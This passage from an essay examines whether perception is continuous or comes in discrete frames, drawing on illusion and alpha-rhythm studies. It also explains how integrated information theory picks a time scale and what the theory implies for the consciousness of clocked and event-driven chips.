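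Fekete, Van de Cruys and colleagues (2018), in their paper *In the interest of saving time*, defend a more careful version of step 3. They agree that the brain need not use time to represent time, and that judging a duration is partly separate from experiencing change. But they insist that if one experience comes before another, the neural events that realize them must come in the same order. They also challenge the view that a single, unchanging brain state could produce the experience of a moving disc. If it could, either the person doesn't really experience the disc in different places at different times, or the experience changes while the brain state does not, which would mean that experience doesn't depend entirely on the brain.

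Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019), in *Building perception block by block*, accept something like the first option. They think one brain state can encode the whole movement, and that the experience of movement only seems to extend in time. They acknowledge that this is close to illusionism, the view that the felt qualities of experience only seem to exist as distinct things. People who reject illusionism will see this as a serious drawback.

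Fekete and colleagues' principle does not rule out a clocked machine, however, because it concerns order, and a machine that moves in steps also goes through its states in order. To show that the process must be continuous, we would need to know that an experience of movement has a different part for each of infinitely many instants. We can't learn that by introspection. People generally need a gap of about 25 milliseconds to see two flashes as separate, and one to three milliseconds to hear two clicks as separate. White compares the possible grain of perception to the pixels of a digital photograph, which are usually too small to see.

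### Wagon wheels and brain rhythms

Some researchers think perception comes in much longer frames, which would make step 2 false. One source of evidence is an illusion familiar from films, in which a turning wagon wheel seems to go backwards. Suppose a camera takes 13 pictures per second and 10 spokes pass a given point each second. Between pictures, each spoke moves 10/13 (77 percent) of the way to the next spoke's position. The spoke nearest to that position in the new picture is 23 percent of a gap behind it, so the wheel seems to turn slowly backwards.

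A real wheel under steady light also sometimes appears to turn backwards. VanRullen (2016), in *Perceptual Cycles*, suggests that the visual system may sample the scene about 13 times per second. In an experiment that VanRullen and two colleagues published in 2005, people reported reversals most often when a pattern of black and white spokes alternated about 10 times per second. This peak disappeared when they had to do another task at the same time, which suggests that attention does the sampling.

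White raises several problems. Even at the peak, people reported a reversal on no more than 30 percent of trials. In other experiments, the illusion took at least 14 seconds of watching to appear, and when people watched two patterns at once, one could seem to reverse while the other didn't. The peak rate also halved when the spokes differed in colour instead of brightness. A camera would produce the illusion immediately, whether the spokes differed in colour or brightness. White thinks the illusion may occur because attention loses track of which spoke is which.

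Other evidence comes from the alpha rhythm, a fluctuation in the brain's electrical activity that repeats about ten times per second. If perception works in cycles, a faint flash should be easier to see at some points, or phases, of the cycle than at others. VanRullen combined ten experiments from one laboratory, each with 9 to 18 people, in which perception varied although the stimulus did not. The phase of the brain's rhythms just before the stimulus helped predict what people perceived, especially at about 7 and 11 cycles per second. Across the wider literature, phase typically explained 10 to 20 percent of the trial-to-trial variation.

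VanRullen distinguishes rhythmic perception, in which sensitivity rises and falls, from discrete perception, in which the rhythm also determines whether two events seem simultaneous. Some studies support discrete perception. For example, people with slower alpha rhythms tended to need a longer gap between two flashes to see them as separate. VanRullen thinks the two kinds of perception differ in degree, and that noisy measurements may hide the true size of the effects. White replied in a letter to the journal Inference (2022) that if the rhythm works like a camera shutter, the shutter never closes and only lets through about 20 percent less information at some times than at others.

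Several laboratories then failed to reproduce the effect of alpha phase on detection. Pilipenko, McGowan and Samaha (2026), in *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning*, tested it again with only six people but 6,020 trials each. A patch of visual noise appeared for 8 milliseconds, and on half the trials it contained a faint striped target. Because the other half had no target, the researchers could separate real sensitivity from a mere readiness to say yes. They measured sensitivity as

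d′ = (average signal with target − average signal without) / standard deviation

where the signal is the evidence for a target inside the observer's visual system. Average d′ was 1.54, and it varied by about 0.21 between the best and worst phases. For an observer with no bias towards either answer, that is roughly the difference between being right 79 percent of the time and 76 percent. The effect was statistically significant in three of the six people individually.

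At the best phase, people detected more targets, had fewer false alarms, and gave more consistent answers to identical stimuli. Pilipenko and colleagues conclude that the alpha rhythm changes the amount of noise in the visual system. This is good evidence for rhythmic perception, but a system that is slightly noisier ten times per second still takes in information all the time.

### Whether one alpha cycle is one frame

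In the flash-lag illusion, a moving object seems to be ahead of a spot that flashes right beside it. *The Flash-Lag, Fröhlich and Related Motion Illusions Are Natural Consequences* (2018) explains this with perceptual moments of 100 to 150 milliseconds. The visual system registers a moving object only where it is at the end of each moment. A flash usually happens earlier in the moment, so by the end the object has moved on. If a moment lasts T seconds and the object moves at speed v, the average lag is

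lag = v · T/2

Suppose each moment lasts one alpha cycle and a rod rotates at 180 degrees per second. Someone with an alpha rhythm of 8 cycles per second should see a lag of about 11 degrees, and someone with a rhythm of 12 cycles per second should see a lag of 7.5 degrees.

Cottier, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence That Resting‐State Individual Alpha Frequency Represents a Mechanism*, looked for such a relationship in 61 people. They measured each person's alpha rhythm during five minutes of rest with closed eyes, and separately tested them on eight illusions of this general kind. Alpha frequency did not correlate with the strength of any illusion. A person's rhythm at rest may differ from their rhythm during the task. The study could also have missed a weak correlation, but if one alpha cycle were one frame, the correlation shouldn't be weak.

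Other recent results do connect alpha frequency with timing. *Individual alpha frequency predicts the sensitivity of time perception* (Morrow, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a link between alpha frequency and how well 55 people judged durations. *Parietal alpha frequency shapes own-body perception by modulating the temporal integration* (2026) links alpha frequency to how people combine signals from different senses, but notes that another recent study found no relationship between alpha frequency and perceptual sensitivity. A faster rhythm may well help people separate events in time without dividing their experience into frames.

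### Percepts that form hundreds of milliseconds late

*Time Slices* (Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski, 2016) proposes a kind of discrete perception that doesn't depend on a regular rhythm. Its main evidence is an experiment with two images, each showing a pair of vertical bars, one above the other. In the first image, one bar was slightly offset from the other, and in the second it was offset in the opposite direction. Each image appeared for 30 milliseconds in the same place. People saw only one pair of bars, with an offset that averaged the two.

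The researchers then applied a magnetic pulse to the visual cortex at different times. According to White's letter, a pulse 45 to 120 milliseconds after the first image appeared made the second image dominate the average, while a pulse after 145 to 370 milliseconds made the first one dominate. The brain was therefore still combining the images about 310 milliseconds after both had gone. In a later experiment with a moving stream of bars, such integration lasted 290 to 450 milliseconds in different people, averaging about 370.

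Herzog and colleagues explain such results with a two-stage model. In the first stage, the brain analyses the scene unconsciously and almost continuously, with fine temporal resolution. In the second, a conscious percept appears all at once when the processing settles into a stable state. Durations are part of the percept, much as colours are. If a green line appears for 50 milliseconds, the person later has a percept that includes the labels "green" and "50 milliseconds", but doesn't experience the line *for* 50 milliseconds. Percepts come at irregular intervals because some scenes take longer to analyse than others.

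White answers that the brain integrates different kinds of information over different periods. People can combine parts of a word that appear within about 80 milliseconds, corners of a square within 240, and some dot patterns within 500. White infers that the result of each process becomes conscious separately, whenever that process finishes. The variation weakens the idea that everything a person perceives becomes conscious together, but it doesn't by itself refute Herzog and colleagues, who never claimed that all percepts take equally long.

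Fekete and colleagues think late revisions are compatible with continuous perception. We could experience events slightly late, with the brain using a sliding window, so that what happens just after an event can affect how we perceive it. Doerig and colleagues reply that a sliding window gives the wrong result for apparent motion, in which two discs flash in turn and people see one disc moving. The window would contain only the first disc, then both, then only the second. People should therefore see a still disc, a moving disc and another still disc, but they see only the moving one.

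This is a good objection to a window that simply outputs whatever it contains. However, a continuous process could also use later evidence to suppress the still discs. The illusions show that perception involves delay and revision, which are possible with or without frames. The multiple drafts model raises the same problem for the second stage of Herzog and colleagues' account, since it denies that a finished percept becomes conscious at a particular moment.

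Fekete and colleagues also ask whether neurons could switch between frames quickly enough. To show a moving disc at ten successive positions in 350 milliseconds, the brain would need about 29 updates per second. They used recordings from an awake monkey's visual cortex to predict how the cortex would respond to a signal that switches abruptly. The predicted activity had distinct steps at 2 switches per second but rose and fell smoothly at 20. Doerig and colleagues answer that their model needs one state for the whole movement, not ten. The recordings are therefore stronger evidence against a rapid series of snapshots than against the two-stage model.

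*Modelling Consciousness within Mental Monism* quotes White's remark that it isn't clear what evidence would demonstrate discrete frames. People can report what they perceived and in what order, but a delayed, continuous experience and a sudden percept with time labels could lead to the same reports.

### Frames without a clock, and flow with one

If the two-stage model is right, human experience is discrete, but the brain is still not clocked. A percept may take 400 milliseconds to form, and during that time the neurons keep changing, with no signal that makes them all change together. The process more closely resembles a metastable latch settling on a 0 or a 1. Each percept appears when its processing is complete, so its timing is more like Loihi's barrier than a clock edge.

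The alpha rhythm is closer to a clock because it repeats at fairly regular intervals. But VanRullen finds several rhythms at different rates and rejects the old idea that one central rhythm samples all of perception. None of these rhythms holds the brain's state fixed between beats the way a flip-flop holds its value between clock edges.

If perception were discrete, the argument from flow would still fail, because step 2 would be false. Someone could keep believing that experience requires the continuous activity between percepts, but could no longer cite the smoothness of experience as evidence. Integrated information theory, the subject of the next section, treats the stream of consciousness as a series of snapshots.

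Suppose experience is continuous. If step 4 requires only that *some* physical process behind the experience changes continuously, an ordinary processor meets the requirement, because its voltages do. To exclude the processor, an opponent has to say that only its stored values matter, and that these change abruptly.

This is awkward for Fekete and Edelman, because their argument about half-updated states depends on taking into account what the machine does between the steps of the simulation, and between those steps its voltages change continuously. They could reply that these voltages follow the wrong pattern, since they swing between high and low while a neuron's voltage climbs gradually towards its threshold. That may be true, but then the objection is to the pattern, and continuity by itself is not enough.

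Someone might instead require that the quantities that correspond to a neuron's state change continuously. Digital event-driven chips and ordinary processors would fail this test, while analog neurons like those of DYNAP-SE would pass. If these quantities may change in steps too small for anyone to notice, a clocked processor can also pass.

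## How integrated information theory selects a time scale

According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, the length of a snapshot of experience depends on how strongly a system's parts affect one another over different intervals. The theory does not base this length on illusions or brain rhythms. In principle, someone could calculate the length from a complete description of the system's causes and effects, without asking anyone what they perceive.

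In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) start from experience. They list properties they think every conceivable experience has, then look for a physical property to match each one. Two matter most here. An experience is unitary, so the system behind it must be more than a collection of separate parts. It is also definite, so there must be a fact about which parts belong to the system and over what interval they act.

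### From transition probabilities to φ

The theory measures unity with a quantity called integrated information, written φ. In outline, the calculation has five steps:

1. Divide the system into units, each with two states, such as on and off.
2. Put the system into each of its possible states and record how likely every other state is to follow. The resulting table is the transition probability matrix.
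3. Use the table to work out how much the present state raises the probability of a particular next state and a particular previous one. This is the system's cause-effect power over itself.
4. Partition the system by replacing the signals between some of its parts with random ones, and work out how much of that power disappears.
5. Find the partition that does the least damage, allowing for the number of connections it cuts. φ is the loss from that partition, for causes or for effects, whichever is smaller.

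Take the two units that copy each other, from the section on update schedules, and suppose that each copies correctly 90 percent of the time. If both are on, the chance that both are on after the next update is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If random signals replace those from A to B, B has only an even chance of being on, and the probability that both are on drops to 0.45. The loss from this cut is

0.81 · log₂(0.81 / 0.45) ≈ 0.69

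If some cut loses nothing, φ is zero, and the theory doesn't count the units as a single system.

The answer depends on the interval. If we look at the pair at every second update, each unit's state depends only on its own earlier state, which its partner has copied and passed back, so there is no dependence between the units for a cut to remove.

Researchers have revised the measure of integrated information several times. Older papers use the symbol Φ and a different calculation, so their values are not comparable with newer ones.

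### The exclusion rule

A brain contains many overlapping systems, such as the whole cortex, one region of it and a single neuron. We can describe each of them millisecond by millisecond or second by second. Under the theory's exclusion rule, only the combination of units and grain with the highest φ is conscious, and any system that overlaps it is not. The grain includes the size of the units, what counts as their two states, and the temporal grain, which is the length of time one state covers.

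The choice of time scale depends entirely on this rule. Someone could agree that experience is definite and still ask why the highest φ should make it so. Tononi and his colleagues appeal to a "principle of maximal existence", which says that among competing candidates, only the one that exists most actually exists. They take φ to measure how much a thing exists. This is a metaphysical assumption that no experiment has tested. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, are sympathetic to much of the theory and consider exclusion a reasonable assumption, but note that it is arguably the only one of the theory's basic properties that is not obvious from introspection.

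Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, ask what happens if two temporal grains tie for the highest φ. Under the theory's current definition, a conscious system must have a higher φ than every system it overlaps, so neither would qualify. An exact tie is unlikely in a noisy brain, but a near-tie is a more realistic worry, because a tiny change in one connection could then switch the temporal grain of someone's experience from, say, 30 milliseconds to 300.

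### Two ways to build a larger unit

Hoel and colleagues showed in *Can the macro beat the micro?* (2016) that a system's causal power, measured by Φ, can peak at a coarser level of description, even though the finest level leaves nothing out. This happens in systems where one state can lead to several others, or several states lead to the same one. Grouping the units can average out the noise and make the larger units' causes and effects more specific.

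In *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (2018), Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi distinguish two kinds of grouping. Coarse-graining averages over the parts, so it doesn't matter which ones are on. For example, a pair might count as on if both members are on, and as off if either is off. Black-boxing uses the state of one output part at one moment and ignores the box's internal activity. A five-part box might receive input at one time step and produce output three steps later.

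Both methods can group time steps as well as parts. Averaging suits parts that do similar things, while black-boxing suits a neuron, whose synapses, cell body and axon do different things. With black-boxing, the time between input and output becomes a natural time step for the larger unit.

Marshall and colleagues applied black-boxing to a network of on-off elements that models how fission yeast controls cell division. They found groupings at which Φ was higher than at slightly finer or coarser ones, and some of these local peaks were stable as the simulated cell went through its cycle. One system can have several local peaks, which may help a biologist choose a useful level of description, but under the exclusion rule only the highest of the overlapping candidates counts.

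*Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two units that is small enough to check by hand. At the next update, each unit will be on with a probability of 0.95 if both units are on now, 0.06 if only its neighbour is on, and 0.05 otherwise. When both units are off, the pair has a φ of 0.005.

Now treat the pair as one larger unit that is on only when both its members are. If the larger unit is off, it stays off with a probability of 0.9972, averaged over the three ways it can be off. If it is on, it goes off with a probability of 0.0975. Averaging these two gives a probability of 0.5473 for being off next. A single unit has no parts to separate, so its φ is the smaller of two numbers:

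effect: 0.9972 · log₂(0.9972 / 0.5473) ≈ 0.863

cause: 0.9109 · log₂(0.9972 / 0.5473) ≈ 0.788

The figure 0.9109 is the probability that the unit was off one update earlier, given that it is off now. The larger unit's φ is therefore 0.788, more than a hundred times that of the pair. Either member may come on by accident, but the two rarely come on together, so the larger unit affects its own future much more reliably.

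The 2026 paper also requires a larger unit to have a higher φ among its parts than any smaller system within it. Without this condition, one could build a powerful "unit" out of parts that hardly interact. In one of the paper's examples, each part has a φ of 0.024 alone, but a weakly connected pair has a φ of only 0.005, so the pair cannot serve as a unit.

At a coarse temporal grain, a larger unit's state depends on its parts' updates over a recent window of time. The window slides forward continuously instead of dividing time into blocks, so the unit's state can change at every fine update. If the parts update every millisecond, a unit with a 30-millisecond grain can also change state every millisecond.

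Searching all the possible grains is hopeless in practice. For n parts observed over τ updates, the number of ways to define the larger unit's two states is

2^(2^(τ·n)) − 2

With two parts, this is 14 for one update, 65,534 for two and more than 10¹⁹ for three.

### Why the best interval can lie in the middle

A simple pair of units shows why a cause may have its greatest effect after an intermediate delay. Unit A flips between +1 and −1 at random moments, on average 5 times per second. Unit B copies A's current value at random moments, on average 100 times per second.

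Suppose we set A to +1 and B is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Let a and b be their average values t seconds later, over many trials. Each flip reverses A, which changes its value by twice its size, so

da/dt = −10a, which gives a = exp(−10t)

B moves towards A at a rate of 100 per second:

db/dt = 100 · (a − b), which gives b = (10/9) · (exp(−10t) − exp(−100t))

The value of b is also A's influence on B: the probability that B is +1 if A started at +1, minus the same probability if A started at −1. It peaks when the two exponentials change at the same rate:

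10 · exp(−10t) = 100 · exp(−100t), so t = ln(10) / 90 ≈ 0.026 seconds

| Time since A was set | A's influence on B |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0 |
| 1 ms | 0.09 |
| 10 ms | 0.60 |
| 26 ms | 0.77 |
| 100 ms | 0.41 |
| 300 ms | 0.06 |

At first, B has not had time to copy A. Later, A has probably flipped, so its original value matters less. If both rates were a thousand times higher, the peak would come after 26 microseconds and be just as high. The interval at which the influence peaks depends on how fast the units work, but its strength there depends only on the ratio of their rates.

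This influence differs from φ, which is zero for the pair at every interval. B never affects A, so cutting the connection from B to A loses nothing. φ can peak only if A and B affect each other.

Leung and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, simulated a system of this kind, in which two noisy voltages influenced each other after a delay of 10 time steps. They classified each voltage as high or low and calculated Φ over different intervals. Φ peaked at about 0.13 at 10 steps, whether they compared states 10 steps apart or first averaged the voltages in blocks of 10. Φ was lower at the finest interval, a single step, because the two voltages do not affect each other that quickly.

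Real brains gave a less clear result. Leung and Tsuchiya analysed recordings from 15 places in the brains of 13 fruit flies, two places at a time. They used two methods, one that compared separated states and one that averaged. Φ was highest at the shortest intervals with one method and at the longest with the other. It had no peak in between, whether the flies were awake or anaesthetized. The ratio of waking to anaesthetized Φ peaked at about 5 milliseconds, but only when they compared separated states. This is at most a hint of a preferred time scale, and each calculation covered only two signals from a whole brain.

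### Whether φ exists for a continuous system

The calculation assumes that time advances in steps and that each unit has a finite number of states, but membrane voltages vary continuously in both time and value. Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, argued that the measure therefore has no definite value for physical systems in general. They raised three problems.

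The first was that the version of the theory current in 2019 needed a measure of distance between states but did not determine which one to use. Version 4.0 introduced a different measure, which Albantakis and colleagues present as the only one that meets the theory's requirements.

The second problem concerns continuous values. The calculation starts by treating all of a system's states as equally likely. That works for two states or a thousand, but not for a quantity with no exact limits, such as a neuron's voltage. Researchers could sort the voltages into a finite number of ranges, but they would then have to show that φ doesn't grow without limit as the ranges get narrower. Marshall and colleagues' 2026 rules avoid part of this difficulty by allowing every unit exactly two states, however large the unit is. The calculation must still start from a finest level of two-state units.

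The third problem is memory. The table of transition probabilities assumes that the present state alone determines what is likely to happen next, and whether this is true depends on how we describe the system. If we record only whether a leaky neuron is spiking, we can't say how likely it is to spike in the next millisecond, because that depends on the voltage left over from earlier inputs. Barrett and Mediano add that the exclusion rule makes this worse, because it requires comparing φ across all possible grains, and one grain without a definite φ leaves the maximum undefined.

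Barrett and Mediano considered treating every possible past history as equally likely, but for some systems the result doesn't converge as the history gets longer. In 2021, Kleiner and Tull proposed using whole future histories instead of only the next state. Barrett and colleagues reply that the calculation still requires predicting one part of the system without knowing the state of another, and that if the past matters, assigning probabilities to the unknown part's present state isn't enough.

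Marshall and colleagues' procedure suggests a better answer. To find what follows from a larger unit's state, they consider every sequence of fine states that would produce that state, give each sequence the same weight, and average the results. This yields a definite probability even if the larger unit seems to have a memory when observed from outside. But the procedure works only if the finest level has discrete units, a shortest time step, and a complete description without memory. Barrett and colleagues object that the most successful theories in physics describe continuous fields that change in continuous time. Space and time might be discrete at extremely small scales, but supporters of integrated information theory don't rely on this.

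In Leung and Tsuchiya's simulations, Φ still peaked at 10 steps when the delay varied randomly between 9 and 11, so that the present state no longer determined what was likely next. However, its value fell from about 0.13 to 0.025 with the method that compared separated states. A calculation that ignores memory can evidently find the right interval in a simple case, but the theory identifies φ with a real property of the system, so it needs a definition that always works.

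Barrett and his co-authors would prefer to rebuild the theory around the shape of a continuous field at one instant, particularly the brain's electromagnetic field. Nobody has yet found a suitable formula. If someone did, the calculation would no longer refer to past and future states, so there would be no time step to choose.

Nobody has calculated φ for a real physical system. The best-known evidence for the theory comes from experiments in which researchers apply a magnetic pulse to the brain and measure how varied its electrical response is. The response is more varied and more widespread when people are awake than in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. Barrett and colleagues consider this encouraging, but point out that it also fits weaker versions of the theory and some rival theories. The experiments don't test whether the grain with the highest φ is the grain of experience.

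### Why time might seem to flow within one state

If each experience corresponds to one state, the theory has to explain why a melody seems to unfold. In *Why does time feel the way it does?*, Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024) propose that the feeling comes from how the units are connected, and they describe time as "a structure, not a process."

Their model is a row of seven units, a to g. Each connects strongly to its neighbour on one side and weakly to its neighbour on the other. A delay line outside the row passes each tone along, so the tone switches on g first and then each unit in turn towards a. If one state lasts 30 milliseconds, the row holds a trace of the last 210 milliseconds. When g and d are both on, one tone has just arrived and another came about 90 milliseconds earlier.

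Comolatti and colleagues try to explain the feeling by what each group of units can cause and be caused by. A delay line alone would not explain it, because its positions stand for times only to someone who already knows how to read them. Under the theory, the group c, d, e and f has its cause in d, e and f and its effect in c, d and e. The cause is closer to the "now" end of the row and the effect is closer to the "then" end. Of the 127 possible groups, 79 have their own irreducible causes and effects. Many of these overlap in an orderly way, like the moments within a melody, where short moments lie inside longer ones, and neighbouring moments share a part and join into a longer one.

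The researchers contrast this with a grid whose connections run equally in both directions, so that causes and effects coincide. They think such a grid explains why space feels extended but doesn't seem to flow.

If this proposal is right, the argument from flow in the previous section fails at its third step, because an experience need not have the same temporal structure as the process behind it. A state lasting 30 milliseconds could contain an experienced present of 210 milliseconds, and a row that stayed in one state would still support an experience of flowing time. The proposal resembles the retentional account, but adds a physical structure that is supposed to explain how a single state can present events as successive.

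The model's weak point is the step from structure to feeling. It explains why the parts of an experience might have a direction and an order, but it is less clear why they should feel like time passing and not like some other ordered thing, such as a slope or a scale from dark to light. For this step, Comolatti and colleagues rely on the theory's general claim that an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects.

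The model predicts that stimulating units near the "then" end should make a person hear a sound as slightly earlier, and that a longer row should support a longer present. Testing these predictions will be difficult because nobody knows where in the brain such rows are, though the researchers suggest parts of the auditory cortex. They chose the figure of 30 milliseconds to match experiments on perception rather than calculating it from φ. On their view, consciousness doesn't require flow, since people report timeless experiences during deep meditation.

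### A revised measure that requires alternatives

Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, proposed a change that affects which grain the theory selects. Under version 4.0, a unit that always kept its state had the highest φ a single unit could have. They object that such a unit, left to itself, has no alternative states, so its present state makes no difference to anything. Under their revised measure, a system must still make one state more likely than the others, but it must now also leave the others possible.

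For a single unit that keeps its state with a probability p of at least one half, the new formula is

φ = the smaller of p · log₂(2p) and −log₂(p)

The first term is the old measure, which rises with reliability. The second falls to zero when p is 1. In the published version, *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026) calculate that φ is highest, at 0.427, when p is 0.744. A system that is deterministic at every grain now has a φ of zero, which clearly matters for digital computers.

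The change reverses the result of the two-unit example. The larger unit stays off with a probability of 0.9972, so its φ is at most −log₂(0.9972), or about 0.004. This is just below the pair's 0.005, so the theory selects the finer grain. Mayner and colleagues found that the theory still selects the larger unit in noisier versions of the example, where each unit's chance of coming on by accident is above 0.096.

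The revision may also change the choice of interval. In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall and colleagues explained that a single unit could never have a higher φ over several updates than over one, because the randomness of each update adds to the last. Under the new measure, some added randomness can help. Consider a unit that keeps its state with a probability of 0.9 at each update:

| Updates between observations | Probability of the same state | φ, version 4.0 | φ, revised |
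|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.763 | 0.152 |
| 2 | 0.820 | 0.585 | 0.286 |
| 3 | 0.756 | 0.451 | 0.404 |
| 4 | 0.705 | 0.349 | 0.349 |

The old measure is highest at the shortest interval, while the new one is highest at three updates. The theory's other conditions on larger units might still rule out the longer interval, and Mayner and colleagues' examples group units, not updates. But if the conditions allow it, a very reliable unit would have a longer time scale than a noisy one, because its future takes more updates to become uncertain.

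## What integrated information theory implies for clocked and event-driven chips

If experience depends on φ, a machine could imitate a brain perfectly and still feel almost nothing. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, claim this about digital computers, including one that simulates every neuron and synapse in a human brain. They argue that a simulated brain doesn't have a brain's causal powers, just as a simulated star doesn't bend the space around the computer. The theory still applies to the computer as a physical object, but the analysis has to cover its transistors and wires instead of the neurons in its program.

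Tononi and Koch suspect that the transistors would form many tiny systems with low Φ rather than one large system, because a logic gate exchanges signals with only a few other gates, whereas a cortical neuron may have 10,000 inputs. They add that the tiny systems would exist at the time scale of the computer's clock. At 1 GHz that is a nanosecond, a hundred-millionth of the roughly 100 milliseconds they suggest for a human experience. They predict "next to nothing" rather than nothing because they think even a light sensor wired to a one-bit memory has a trace of experience.

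In this argument, the clock determines how brief the tiny systems' experiences are. The wiring is what keeps them tiny.

### A computer with 117 units

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, tested this suspicion on a computer small enough to analyse. It simulates a target made of four two-state units, called P, Q, R and S. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, describe how the computer works:

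1. Four data registers hold the simulated states of P, Q, R and S.
2. Other registers store the target's rules, as a table of which state follows which.
3. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects one of several inputs, uses the present state to look up the next one.
4. Buffers hold the result until the clock lets the data registers change.

The computer takes eight updates to simulate one step of the target, and its data registers keep their old values until the end of those eight updates. The registers therefore go through the same sequence of states as the target for as long as both run.

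The target forms a single complex, the theorists' term for a system with a higher φ than any competing system that overlaps it. The whole computer has a φ of zero and splits into 24 small complexes, each with a Φ of at most 6. Φ is the sum of the contributions of all the causes and effects within a complex, and the theorists treat it as the amount of experience. The researchers also tried a different target, which followed rule 110. Its causal structure differed substantially from the first target's, but the computer's structure stayed simple, even though it simulated the new target just as faithfully. Marshall and colleagues add that a larger computer of the same design could simulate any target and would still split into smaller complexes.

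A clock is enough to explain why the computer as a whole has zero integrated information. If the clock runs freely, as clocks usually do, it affects the registers but nothing affects it, so cutting every connection into it changes nothing. But the clock doesn't explain why the rest of the computer divides into separate systems, because the theory also applies to systems that exclude the clock.

If we treat eight updates as one, the four data registers change just as the target does. But Marshall and colleagues report that coarser descriptions such as this one also fail, partly because the groups of components that qualify as units do not correspond to what the computer is simulating. A matching description would need four separate units, each including the circuitry that computes its next state, but P, Q, R and S share that circuitry. These shared pathways, which Marshall and colleagues call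 bottlenecks, remain however long an interval we choose.

The target is deterministic, so under the revised measure described in the previous section, its φ at the grain of single updates would also be zero. The comparison therefore needs repeating with noisy units, which Marshall and colleagues plan to include in future work.

### Why the computer does not inherit the target's φ

Campero and colleagues discuss an objection that Chalmers raised on social media. The theory's table of transition probabilities defines a probabilistic automaton, an abstract machine that an ordinary computer can implement. Applying the theory means searching every grain for the highest φ, so it seems that the search should find the implemented automaton and give the computer the same φ as the system the table describes.

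Campero and colleagues answer that φ is low at every level of description, because simulated parts affect each other only through underlying components such as a serial processor. Their answer depends on what it means to cut a connection. In a physical network, someone could replace the signal from P to Q with noise and leave the signal from P to R alone. The computer has no wire that carries only P's influence on Q. A programmer could get the same effect by editing the table of rules, and a functionalist may think that is enough, but under the theory only physical parts and the signals between them count.

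A neuron also influences its neighbours through intermediate components, such as ion channels and chemical messengers, so their presence can't be the whole problem. But each synapse has its own channels and messengers, while the computer uses one multiplexer for everything. In *What we are is more than what we do*, Albantakis and Tononi (2021) therefore expect computers to break up into smaller systems regardless of the software they run, but think a silicon brain with a causal structure like ours would be conscious as we are.

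*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) challenges this conclusion with a version of the neuron-replacement argument. Tiny robots replace Tononi's neurons one at a time without his knowledge. Each robot sends its neuron's inputs to an external computer and passes on the outputs the computer returns. The computer also takes over the connections between replaced neurons. By the end, φ is negligible, but "Twin Tononi" still defends the theory and insists that he is conscious. He then sees a scan showing that his biological neurons are inactive. He can doubt the scan, deny that he is conscious, or accept that a digital simulation can be conscious. Shanahan thinks he would have to choose the last.

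Shanahan also imagines switching Tononi to the computer, torturing him and switching him back. According to the theory, Tononi would feel nothing during the torture. Shanahan doubts that any supporter of the theory would agree to the same procedure for $10,000, even if all memory of the torture were erased before the switch back. He may be right, but this is weak evidence against the theory, because someone who was 90 percent sure the theory was true would still have good reason to refuse.

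Shanahan's point about self-knowledge is more serious. Tononi and Koch start from the certainty that they are conscious, yet high φ plays no causal role in anyone's claim to be conscious. Tononi and his twin make the same claims through matching chains of cause and effect. A supporter can reply that Tononi's certainty comes from having the experience, not from whatever makes him report it. But researchers test the theory against people's reports, and if the supporter is right, those reports would be the same without the experience.

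Shanahan had to move the connections as well as the neurons. If each neuron were replaced by a separate clocked chip with the same wiring, most of the physical feedback would remain and φ might stay high. Both procedures could keep the same timing, so any difference in φ would come from the wiring.

### Changing the wiring and the timing separately

Campero and colleagues reproduce an example from the theory's own literature that compares three systems with the same timing. Each system has three two-state units, counts input pulses and produces an output after the eighth. All three go through their overall states in the same cycle, one step per pulse. They differ only in how their units connect and interact. The first forms a single complex with a high Φ. The second has the same φ but a lower Φ, because fewer groups of its units have causes and effects of their own. The third has a φ of zero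 and splits in two.

We can also keep the direction of influence fixed and change the timing. In a synchronous binary counter, all the digits change at a shared clock edge. In a ripple counter, each digit triggers the next, with no shared clock. In an ordinary counter of either kind, the lowest digit flips at every pulse, whatever the higher digits are. Cutting connections from the higher digits to the lowest therefore changes nothing, so the whole counter has a φ of zero.

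The same is true of any asynchronous circuit that is strictly feed-forward, meaning that its signals never return to the parts they came from. Hanson and Walker (2019) explain in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* that the theory makes physical feedback a necessary condition for consciousness. Removing the clock does not add feedback. Tononi and Koch point out that a large enough feed-forward network could reproduce the behaviour of any network with feedback for a limited number of steps, but would still have a Φ of zero.

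Real asynchronous chips are rarely feed-forward in every detail. On Speck, spikes pass from one layer to the next, but the handshakes also send acknowledgements back, so a busy layer can delay the one before it. This physical feedback might raise φ above zero for some of the circuits. But the acknowledgements indicate only that a transfer is complete, so any structure they created would have little to do with what the network was computing.

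A clocked circuit with feedback can have a positive φ. In the theory's mathematics, time advances in steps, and the integrated four-unit target updates that way. For a physical example, we can wire two flip-flops so that each copies the other at every clock edge. If each copies correctly 90 percent of the time, the loss from cutting the connection from one to the other is about 0.69, as in the previous section. Using a clock to trigger the copying doesn't change the calculation.

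The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks the theory makes high φ too easy to achieve. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he recounts his argument that the theory implies a simple circuit for decoding an error-correcting code would be far more conscious than a person if it were large enough. Tononi accepted this kind of consequence in a reply subtitled "the conscious grid". Someone who finds this consequence absurd has a reason to doubt the theory, but not to think that removing a chip's clock would help make it conscious.

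Under the revised measure, ordinary clocked circuits face a different obstacle, which is their reliability. Suppose a flip-flop keeps its state with a one-in-a-trillion chance of error per step. Its φ as a single unit is then at most

−log₂(1 − 10⁻¹²) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹²

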